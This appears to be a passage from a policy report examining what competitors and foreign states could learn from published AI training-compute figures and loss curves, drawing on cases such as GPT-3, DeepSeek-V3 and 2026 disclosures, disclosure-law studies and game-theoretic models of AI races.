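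Spending gives a similar ceiling. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That quarter's spending would pay for the invented run more than 20 times over.

Some sources break down a company's total compute by use. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic and the Chinese companies Minimax and Z.ai separates compute for research and development from other compute, relying on press reports for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. A rival could use these to lower its upper estimate of the compute used in a final training run, but research compute also includes a great many experiments.

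Investors are another audience for such figures. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as companies must before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) call the filing the first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company. They complain that it didn't show how much Anthropic paid Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that the company had not yet filed its contracts to buy computing power from them.

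Rivals can sometimes learn about a developer's compute because a business partner has to disclose it, even if the developer says nothing. Anthropic's contract to rent computing power from xAI, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month, became public through a filing by SpaceX, which now includes xAI (Smalera, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*). But a contract like this shows what the company can afford to do, and none of these sources shows how much compute went into a particular model.

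### What a foreign state could learn

A foreign state can use the same public sources as a company, and it may also have spies and satellites. Sastry and colleagues note that governments can use classified methods to detect large data centres missing from public reporting. But they add that satellite images may not show whether a data centre is used for AI, and that a determined owner could hide one underground, though this would be expensive. Satellites are therefore better for estimating a company's capacity than the training compute of one model.

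Hackers could learn much more than a compute figure would reveal. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, notes that a security start-up called Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. He argues that a state's hackers could easily steal the leading laboratories' secrets. One break-in doesn't show that any state has done so, and intelligence services keep what they hold secret. But a state that could read a laboratory's training code and logs would know how the model was trained as well as how much compute it used, so it would learn almost nothing from the published figure.

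A rival could also get compute figures from a regulator's files. Sastry and colleagues call a regulator's collection of such reports a "uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage". One reason is that it would contain figures from several companies. A spy who obtained them all could test the companies' models, rank the companies by efficiency, and decide whose methods were most worth stealing.

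US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. An American compute figure would help a Chinese official judge how much the controls had held China back, because it would help them estimate what the missing chips could have achieved.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory can use 50,000 chips as fast as H100s. At 40% utilisation, it would need about 175 days to perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 90 days for the American developer. If its methods were equally good, the shortage of chips would delay the model by about three months. If its methods needed four times as much compute, training would take about 700 days, and most of the delay would come from the methods. The official might then conclude that the country should spend its next billion on researchers.

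American officials could use the same calculation to judge whether the controls work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 10% of the world's AI compute has gone to China since 2022 and 72% to the US. Epoch AI put the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so China's share would be roughly 2 million. That is about 20 times what the invented run needs, although many companies share those chips.

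Smuggling makes the effect harder to judge. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. Assuming $30,000 per chip, that would be 100,000 chips, about enough for the hypothetical training run. If a frontier model needs only 3 × 10^26 FLOP, controls that let this many chips through can't prevent a well-organised laboratory from training one, though they could still limit how many experiments Chinese laboratories run and how many customers they serve. If it needs 3 × 10^27 FLOP, training one on the same chips would take about two and a half years.

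A published figure could also help officials who already knew it argue for a larger budget. A ministry that had learned from spies that an American model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP might be unable to say so in an open budget debate, but it could quote the developer. The developer's figure would also be more persuasive than an outside estimate that might be wrong by a factor of 30. Chinese readers would see the figure quickly, as IT之家 and 机器之心 both reported McCandlish's statement within a day.

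Governments also argue for spending more to match a rival when they lack accurate figures. Sastry and colleagues cite the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created political pressure to expand the American missile programme. They warn that large investments in compute could cause similar suspicion if other countries can't tell what the compute is for. If a ministry had been asking for money to match an American run it estimated at 3 × 10^27 FLOP, a published figure of 3 × 10^26 would weaken its case.

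## Have published figures changed what rivals did?

Rivals have reacted strongly to some announcements that included compute figures, but there is little evidence that the figures themselves changed rivals' plans. Developers usually released other things at the same time, such as their methods or the model itself, which gave rivals more reason to react. The clearest response to a published figure so far has been a rival publishing figures of its own. In other industries, mandatory disclosure laws have had measurable effects on competitors, though not all of those effects look like a race.

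### GPT-3 and the models that followed

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters (175 billion) and training tokens (300 billion), the training compute (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP), the model's design and its results on dozens of tests. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Meta was the first to complete a deliberate copy and release an equally good model, OPT-175B, which took 23 months. These dates come from Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which summarises Ben Cottier's case studies of nine such models, including GPT-3.

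Gopher used 74% more training compute than GPT-3. It would probably have been large in any case, because OpenAI had published its scaling laws four months before GPT-3, and these already gave every large laboratory a reason to train bigger models. DeepMind may also have been trying to exceed OpenAI's compute figure for GPT-3.

The way Cottier chose models also makes the figure look more like a target than it was. Cottier's database defines a GPT-3-like model as one that used about as much training compute as GPT-3, or more, so every model in the study roughly matched or exceeded the published figure. A model with the same ability but a tenth of the compute would not have counted.

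Most of these developers didn't try to copy GPT-3. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, found that until OPT-175B such models spread through incremental research, in which developers made small changes to existing methods and built their own models. The main obstacle was getting enough compute, followed by finding people with the necessary skills. A published figure removes neither obstacle, but a laboratory can use it to estimate how much compute to ask for.

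Cottier (2022), in *The replication and emulation of GPT-3*, compared the resources behind the original and Meta's copy. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Compute cost including trial runs and early experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
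| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project duration | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta paid about a seventh as much as OpenAI for the final training run, partly because it had newer chips. Meta said it wanted a copy so that outside researchers could study the parameters of a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through a paid service. So Meta was reacting more to what OpenAI had withheld than to the compute figure it had published.

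One published figure, the parameter count, does seem to have become a race target. Meta chose 175 billion parameters, the start-up AI21 Labs gave its Jurassic-1 model 178 billion, and the BigScience research collaboration gave BLOOM 176 billion. It was a poor target, as DeepMind showed in 2022 when Chinchilla outperformed both GPT-3 and Gopher with only 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla used almost the same compute as Gopher, but it was smaller and trained on much more text. Developers who matched GPT-3's size had built models too large for the amount of text they used.

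Cottier also argues that attention to information matters as much as its publication. That may explain why rivals matched GPT-3's parameter count so closely, since the count appeared in headlines about the model, while OpenAI put its table of training compute in an appendix.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* stated that training had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to comply with US export controls. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

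2.788 × 10^6 × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

The report didn't highlight a total in FLOP, but it gave the inputs. The model had 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing that total by the chip-hours gives about 330 trillion FLOP/s per chip, roughly a third of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. That is an ordinary rate, so a reader who did the division could see that the claim was plausible. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on many tests, although Llama 3.1 405B had taken more than eleven times as much compute to train.

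For about a month, investors showed little concern, and Nvidia's shares closed at a record high on 6 January 2025. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and made its parameters free to download. Within a week DeepSeek's free app was the most downloaded on Apple's US store. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss in stock-market history. President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

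Investors had known the cost figure for four weeks, while R1 and the app were new, so the figure can't have caused the crash by itself. But it probably affected which shares fell. A good, free Chinese model was bad news for OpenAI whatever it had cost to train. If it had cost only $5.6 million, it was also bad news for the company that sold the chips, because its customers might need fewer of them.

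The figure covered only the final training of V3. DeepSeek's report said that it excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also left out salaries and the further training needed for R1. Many people nonetheless compared it with American companies' total spending on AI. A fairer comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, which took Meta 30.84 million H100-hours to train. At $2 an hour, that is about $62 million, or eleven times DeepSeek's cost. The difference is impressive, but much smaller than many investors seem to have assumed.

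OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the day of the crash that his company would "pull up some releases". This is strong evidence that DeepSeek made a rival hurry, but weaker evidence that the training figure did, because Altman was responding to R1 and praised what it could do for the price. OpenAI had also already said, ten days earlier, that it would release its next reasoning model, o3-mini, in about two weeks, and it did.

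The big technology companies did not treat DeepSeek's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP as a target or reduce their spending to match DeepSeek's. Meta had announced on 24 January that it would invest $60 to $65 billion in 2025, and it kept to that plan after the crash. In early February, Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced plans to invest about $75 billion. Altman said that compute was now more important than ever.

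Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded at the end of January 2025 with an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in which he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He thought DeepSeek's costs roughly fit the existing trend in efficiency, and that the US should tighten its chip controls. Others concluded that the controls had failed or had pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient. In April the US government began to require export licences for the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Concern about DeepSeek may have contributed, but officials had also been considering restrictions on such chips for other reasons.

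Rivals that clearly imitated DeepSeek used much more than its compute figure. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, could base the design of its Kimi K2 model closely on DeepSeek-V3 because DeepSeek had published the design in detail, along with the parameters.

### OpenAI publishes its loss curve

The disclosures of late 2026 are a better test, because OpenAI and Anthropic published numbers without the methods behind them. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (Pachocki, 2026), but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on loss and pass each one only once they could better understand and monitor their models.

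OpenAI gives the loss as "log-perplexity". Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about the next token as the number of equally likely options that would be just as uncertain. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 across the three models.

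Most of that fall was recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

A rival could turn this into a schedule. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, was at 0.761. If the recent rate continued, the time to the top of that range would be:

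(0.761 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.39 years

That is a little under five months, and reaching 0.68 would take just over six. OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732, so it was probably ahead of this schedule internally.

But a rival couldn't easily tell whether it had caught up, because OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, which other companies don't have. A laboratory could try to match GPT-6.2 Astra's test results, but a target loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's private code would be of little use to it.

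A rival might have learned more from the direction of the curve. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the curve as evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving. A company deciding whether to spend its next billion dollars on pretraining or reinforcement learning could use that evidence without knowing OpenAI's methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a newsletter post, pointed out that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come from later stages of training.

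How much of this was new to rivals is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that the jump in the curve matched what was already publicly known. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had then said that Spud, a model from around March 2026, was the result of two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied all the improvements it had accumulated, and then used its growing supply of chips for larger runs. Anyone who already believed this would have learned little from the curve except the exact numbers.

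The numbers may also be less reliable than they look. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had changed how it split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the loss. He also reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve came from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had only a small amount of test data. 机器之心 reported that, according to METR's analysis, capabilities had not sped up as much as the loss. A rival that read the sevenfold acceleration as a sevenfold increase in OpenAI's rate of progress would have overreacted.

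### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded twelve days later, on 4 December, when Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" to OpenAI and published the loss curve for Anthropic's models. Anthropic had faced public pressure to do this. Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic and Google to publish their loss curves, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, had thanked OpenAI and added that the company had shared more than Anthropic.

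Anthropic also wanted to settle a disagreement about using loss alone as a limit. Kaplan opposed this, and the data helped him argue that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's publication still directly caused his reply, which makes this the best-documented case of a published figure changing what a rival did.

The table shows some of the values that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts. The capability scores are from Anthropic's internal index, where higher is better. Anthropic's losses can't be compared with OpenAI's because the two come from different data. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, as Epoch AI reported that week, not in September, as 机器之心 says.

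| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
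| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A rival would probably study the unreleased models most closely. In August Anthropic already had a model with almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which it released in November. By November its best internal model scored almost 7 points above Fable 5.2 and about 10 above GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public, so the true gap may be smaller. A competitor that judged Anthropic by its products would have underestimated it, however thoroughly it tested them.

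A rival's impression of Anthropic's pace also depends mostly on models that Anthropic did not have to mention. 机器之心 described the curve as much steeper in 2026, after a flat stretch in which three successive Sonnet models had the same loss. But the loss of Anthropic's released models fell from 0.250 to 0.237 between April and November 2026, or about 0.022 a year. That is slightly slower than the rate of about 0.027 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 (0.279). With the November internal model as the end point, the rate for 2026 is about 0.043 a year.

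Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, slowed down in at least one respect after OpenAI posted its curve, whereas a rival treating the curve as a race target might have been expected to speed up. 机器之心 reported that on 30 November, eight days after the post, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models' parameters. There is no sign that the curve caused the delay. In September, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Anthropic's best internal model was already well ahead of OpenAI's best released one on its own index, so the company may have felt that it could wait.

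### "Less than 10^26 FLOP"

Sam McCandlish said on the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP. He said outsiders generally overestimated what it took to train Claude, and acknowledged that sharing such figures has competitive drawbacks.

McCandlish had a policy reason for accepting that disadvantage. According to IT之家, Anthropic had recommended since June that lawmakers lower the compute threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and the statement helped show why. He thought the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believed Anthropic's training was more efficient, although he couldn't see their figures. If he was right, knowing this is also useful to a rival.

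Kaplan also predicted that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, 机器之心 reported. He still considered compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company with limited access to chips may therefore have enough compute for the final run but not for the research that would make such a small run good enough.

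The Chinese-language press reported all this quickly. 机器之心 published its article at 6:35 a.m. in Beijing on 5 December, still the afternoon of 4 December in California. It led with the loss curve and the three unreleased models, and covered the compute statement further down. IT之家 made the compute statement its headline that afternoon. In Taiwan, 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) concluded that better algorithms can improve AI without simply piling up chips. The newspaper also noted that Anthropic had not said which algorithms it used or how much each contributed.

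Vladimir Nesov made the most detailed published attempt to use the statement, in backslashN's LessWrong thread. He guessed that most of Anthropic's Opus 4 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and revised his earlier assumptions about their size and training to fit. The training tokens and compute in this table follow from his other figures.

| Nesov's guess for the Opus 4 models | Before the statement | After it |
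|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chips, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |

His estimate of the compute fell by a factor of four, but his estimate of the number of chips fell by only half, because chips work more slowly with 16-bit numbers. He also lowered his forecast for the model whose pretraining Anthropic had postponed, from 6 × 10^27 to about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

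An upper limit for a group of unnamed models led Nesov, a well-informed outsider, to revise half a dozen guesses, though he couldn't tell from it which ones had been wrong. For example, he could have kept his parameter count, cut the number of tokens further, and still ended up below 10^26 FLOP.

The revisions also lowered the compute estimates, a possibility that people who worry about race targets seldom discuss. A rival that had shared Nesov's earlier view would have planned a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match those models, but would have aimed lower after the statement. That might lead a large laboratory to spend less on a single run, but it could also persuade a smaller company that had given up on competing to try again.

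Some readers were more worried about governments than companies. backslashN called the news "really bad" for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because secret projects might need less compute than the agreements' designers had assumed. Another commenter thought this meant that any pause in AI development could not last as long. Nesov was less alarmed. He guessed that Fable 5 had taken about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and that new methods could cut this to a third, so a copy would still need about 10^26 FLOP. He also corrected backslashN, who had misquoted the limit less than a day after it was published. backslashN had applied it to most of Anthropic's frontier models, but McCandlish had referred to most of the year's released models.

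It is too early to tell whether these figures will change rivals' plans. A large training run takes months, and companies order chips and build data centres long before it starts. The reactions up to 5 December came from journalists, researchers and commentators. If a laboratory changed the size of its next run because of the figures, outsiders probably wouldn't find out until well into 2027, and only if the laboratory explained its decision.

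### When the law forces publication: patents

OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic all chose what to publish, and presumably chose numbers they were willing to let rivals see. A legal duty to publish would take away that choice. No law has yet forced AI developers to publish their training compute, but economists have studied what happened when other kinds of companies had to reveal information to competitors.

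American patent law is one case. The US patent office used to keep most applications secret until it granted a patent. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 made it the default to publish applications 18 months after filing. The change took effect on 29 November 2000, according to Baruffaldi and Simeth's *Patents and knowledge diffusion*.

Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimated that the law brought publication forward by about a year and a half. They compared US patents with "twin" European patents, which the law did not cover. A change across the technology industry should have affected both groups, so a change in the US patents alone was probably due to the law.

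After the law took effect, later patents cited US patents more often and sooner, which suggests that knowledge spread faster. An earlier version of the paper also reported that companies more exposed to the change increased research spending by about 4%. This supports the view that disclosure speeds up competitors.

Other results are evidence against a race. Overlap increased between patents on distant but related technologies and decreased between those that were already very similar. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications. Hegde and colleagues see this as a sign that companies duplicated less of each other's research. An inventor who learned early that a competitor had already made the same invention could move on to something else.

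The findings apply only partly to compute figures. A patent application has to explain how an invention works, so publishing one is much more like publishing a training method than publishing a figure such as 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The faster spread of knowledge probably depended on those explanations. The fall in duplication is also hard to apply to AI, because a patent lets its owner stop others from using the invention, which gives competitors a legal reason to work on something else. Nobody can patent an amount of compute, so a rival that sees the figure can still pursue the same goal.

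If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about five in 18 months, the usual delay before a patent application is published. A developer that waited that long to publish its compute would give rivals a figure that the best methods had already made obsolete. Delayed publication might therefore satisfy historians and forecasters while doing the developer little harm.

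### When the law forces publication: company accounts

Company accounts are a closer match for compute figures, since they show how much a business spends and earns but not how its products work. European countries require many private companies to publish accounts, with lighter requirements for those below certain size thresholds. These thresholds differ between countries, and typical company size differs between industries, so the share of companies that must publish full accounts varies widely.

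*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2022) uses this variation to estimate the effect of compulsory publication. It measures the effect on whole industries within each country, so the results include both the harm to companies that had to publish and the benefit to those that read the accounts. It also studies a reform in Germany, where many companies had ignored the duty to publish until the government began to enforce it properly.

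Both approaches gave similar results. Forcing companies to publish their accounts reduced the number of companies in an industry that innovated but not total spending on innovation. Larger companies gained most from reading others' accounts, while small companies lost most because competitors could see which of their products were profitable. Chicago Booth's *Mandated Financial Disclosure Leads to Fewer Innovative Companies* reports that the effect was greatest among small companies "in niche markets with few competitors".

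Frontier AI also has few competitors, but almost all of them are large. The European rules covered thousands of ordinary businesses, and Breuer and colleagues accept that their results might be specific to that setting. If the same thing happened in AI, compulsory publication would most hurt a start-up that had found an unusually efficient way to train its models. Larger companies would learn from its compute figure that the method was worth looking for, and they could hire far more people to find it.

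Total innovation spending did not rise, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that publishing competitors' numbers makes every company spend more. But the total could also have stayed the same if the two biggest companies in an industry had raised their research budgets to beat each other while a dozen small ones cut theirs.

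## Does knowing a rival's position make a race more dangerous?

Knowing a rival's position can make a race more dangerous when the competitors are close together, a small lead decides who wins, and safety work slows them down. When one competitor is far ahead, the same knowledge often makes both more careful. Competitors that know little about each other can also race, as the United States did in the late 1950s when it hurried to match a large Soviet missile force that did not exist.

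Someone who fears that published compute figures would worsen a race needs three things to be true:

1. The figures show developers how far ahead or behind they are.
2. Developers who know this try harder to win.
3. Developers who try harder take less care over safety.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of the later work on this question starts from a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, x, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

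score = x − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI. It succeeds with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that affects everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

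The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, which rarely changes who wins if µ is 10. If µ is 0.5, however, any team can overtake a fully careful rival by doing so.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others do. They compare races in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

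### Two teams, with a small gap and a large gap

Take two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1. Team A has a capability of 1.5.

Suppose Team B has 1.4 and both teams know both numbers. B can score 1.4 by dropping all precautions, and it has nothing to lose by trying, because it values A's success no more than a disaster. A has to score at least 1.4 to stay in front, which leaves it only 0.1 for safety, so it wins with a 90% chance of disaster.

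If B has only 0.4, A can be completely safe and still score 0.5, which B can't reach. The risk is zero.

If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level in this example is half that capability. A chooses a safety level of 0.75 against either version of B, and the risk is 25% in both cases.

If the teams know nothing at all, both choose complete safety. A team that lowered its safety by 0.1 would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now carry a 10% risk of disaster, which cancels the gain.

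| What the teams know | Risk with a small gap (1.5 and 1.4) | Risk with a large gap (1.5 and 0.4) | Average risk over all possible capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 90% | 0% | 42% |

Knowing B's capability makes A act more safely when B is far behind and less safely when B is close, but it increases risk on average because safety can't go above 1, meaning no risk. A was already taking a 25% risk, so learning that B is far behind can remove only those 25 points, while learning that B is close may add another 75.

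With less enmity, B has more to lose from a disaster. To overtake A, it must accept a safety level lower than A's by the size of the gap. It will do so only if winning at that level is worth more than letting A win, so A is secure once:

A's safety − gap = (1 − e) × A's safety

The leader's safety level is therefore the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.1 and e = 0.5, A's safety level is 0.2, and the risk falls from 90% to 80%.

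### When does public information raise the risk?

The paper's abstract says that danger increases as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, but its formulas give more mixed results. This table shows those results for two teams.

| Importance of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if they know their own capability | Risk if they know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
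| 10 | 1 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, but companies that test their own models every day can't realistically stay that ignorant. They can either know only their own position or know everyone's. Public information does the most relative harm when capability matters a great deal. With µ, the weight on capability, at 10, teams that know only their own capability are reckless only when they are weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. Teams that know both capabilities are reckless whenever the two are close, which happens much more often than both teams being weak.

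In the last row, public information reduces the risk. Teams there can gain a lot by cutting corners but don't hate each other enough to do it however dangerous it is. Information also matters less when there are more teams. With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the three risks are 60%, 67% and 67%.

Part of the model's apparent result is built into its assumptions. Each team's capability is fixed, so a team can raise its score only by giving up safety, whereas a real developer can also buy more chips or hire more people. The team with the highest score also always wins, however small its lead.

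### When luck matters more than a small lead

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, two states race for a dangerous military technology, and a lead only improves a state's chances:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 88% if m is 20. If m is infinite, the result is the same as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

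Public information was riskier than private information only when decisiveness was high. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information became riskier at m = 6. Below that, states that could see each other's capabilities took fewer risks on average than states that couldn't.

If luck will probably decide the race, states that are nearly equal gain little from cutting corners, so they become more careful even when they know they are close. A state that knows it is weak but doesn't know how strong its rivals are keeps cutting corners for longer, and luck gives it a better chance of winning with an unsafe technology.

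It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a field's development and high in its final stages, when everyone knows what to do and only needs to do it first. Large laboratories can now forecast some results of a training run, which suggests high decisiveness. But the lead has changed hands several times without ending the race, and a better method can outweigh a large advantage in compute.

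Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster. This possibility raises the risk whatever the states know, because each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. AI fits this version better than the original, since a developer in second place can also lose control of a dangerous model.

### When a visible lead discourages rivals

Economists who study patent races have often found that competitors try less hard when one of them is clearly ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues model two companies that must complete a fixed number of steps to make an invention. Each sees the other's progress only up to the previous period.

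Suppose the patent is worth 20. In each period, a company can stand still, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 3. If both companies have four steps left, both take two steps per period. They finish in two periods, spend 6 each, and have an even chance of getting the patent. If one has four steps left and the other has six, the follower gives up. The leader then takes the cheaper single steps and finishes in four periods at a total cost of 4. A visible lead of two steps cuts total spending from 12 to 4 and doubles the time taken.

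If the follower is only one step behind, it gives up with a probability of 11 in 12, and otherwise rushes to draw level. It can catch up only because the leader can't see what it is doing in the current period. When information arrives with less delay, a smaller lead is enough to make the follower quit, so faster disclosure reduces racing in this model.

Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found a milder version of the effect. The follower stays in the race but works less hard than the leader, and both work harder if the follower catches up.

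These results depend on conditions that frontier AI meets only partly. The winner must take most of the reward, and staying in the race must cost the follower more than it can expect to gain. But several AI companies sell leading models at the same time, so coming second can still be profitable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out that the classic models also leave out any disaster that would harm everyone. It adds to its model a delay before AI companies' internal capabilities become visible to others. Anthropic shortened that delay in December 2026 when it published results for models it had not released.

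Governments may be harder to discourage than companies. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a weak or only moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A highly hostile follower that is close behind is more likely to use it before it is safe.

A secure lead can also make the leader more willing to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a choice between racing and a moratorium, using a similar formula for the chance of winning. If both sides pause, a frontrunner with no real lead has a 50% chance of eventually winning, and one whose lead equals the model's measure of uncertainty has a 73% chance. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing safely 0.5 and a disaster 0, and racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. The frontrunner with the larger lead can expect 0.87 from a joint pause, more than the 0.85 it would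 get from racing even if it were certain to beat its rival. The frontrunner with no real lead can expect only 0.75 from a pause.

### Does the rival think it can catch up?

Whether a rival speeds up or gives up depends on whether it thinks it can still close the gap. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can warn the public about a dangerous ability in its own model. The warning helps others defend themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress. This gives a rival a reason to make its next investment sooner if it thinks it can catch up, but discourages it if it thinks the lead is insurmountable.

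In Ding's model, compulsory publication can also provoke rivals more than voluntary publication does. In a numerical example, 70% of laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and a rival speeds up if it is at least 60% sure that it faces an advanced one. If every laboratory had to publish its findings, a warning would make the rival 70% sure, so it would always speed up. When publication is voluntary, advanced laboratories keep quiet more often because they have more to lose. The rival knows this, so it treats a warning as weaker evidence that the laboratory is advanced and speeds up after only about 61% of warnings. Adding a confidential channel cuts that share to about 8%.

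Ding also found that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident, as long as the laboratory's only reward for giving them is a safer world. This finding doesn't apply to compute figures, because a training total doesn't help people fix anything, as a warning about a software weakness does. Any acceleration that the figures cause therefore comes without an offsetting safety benefit.

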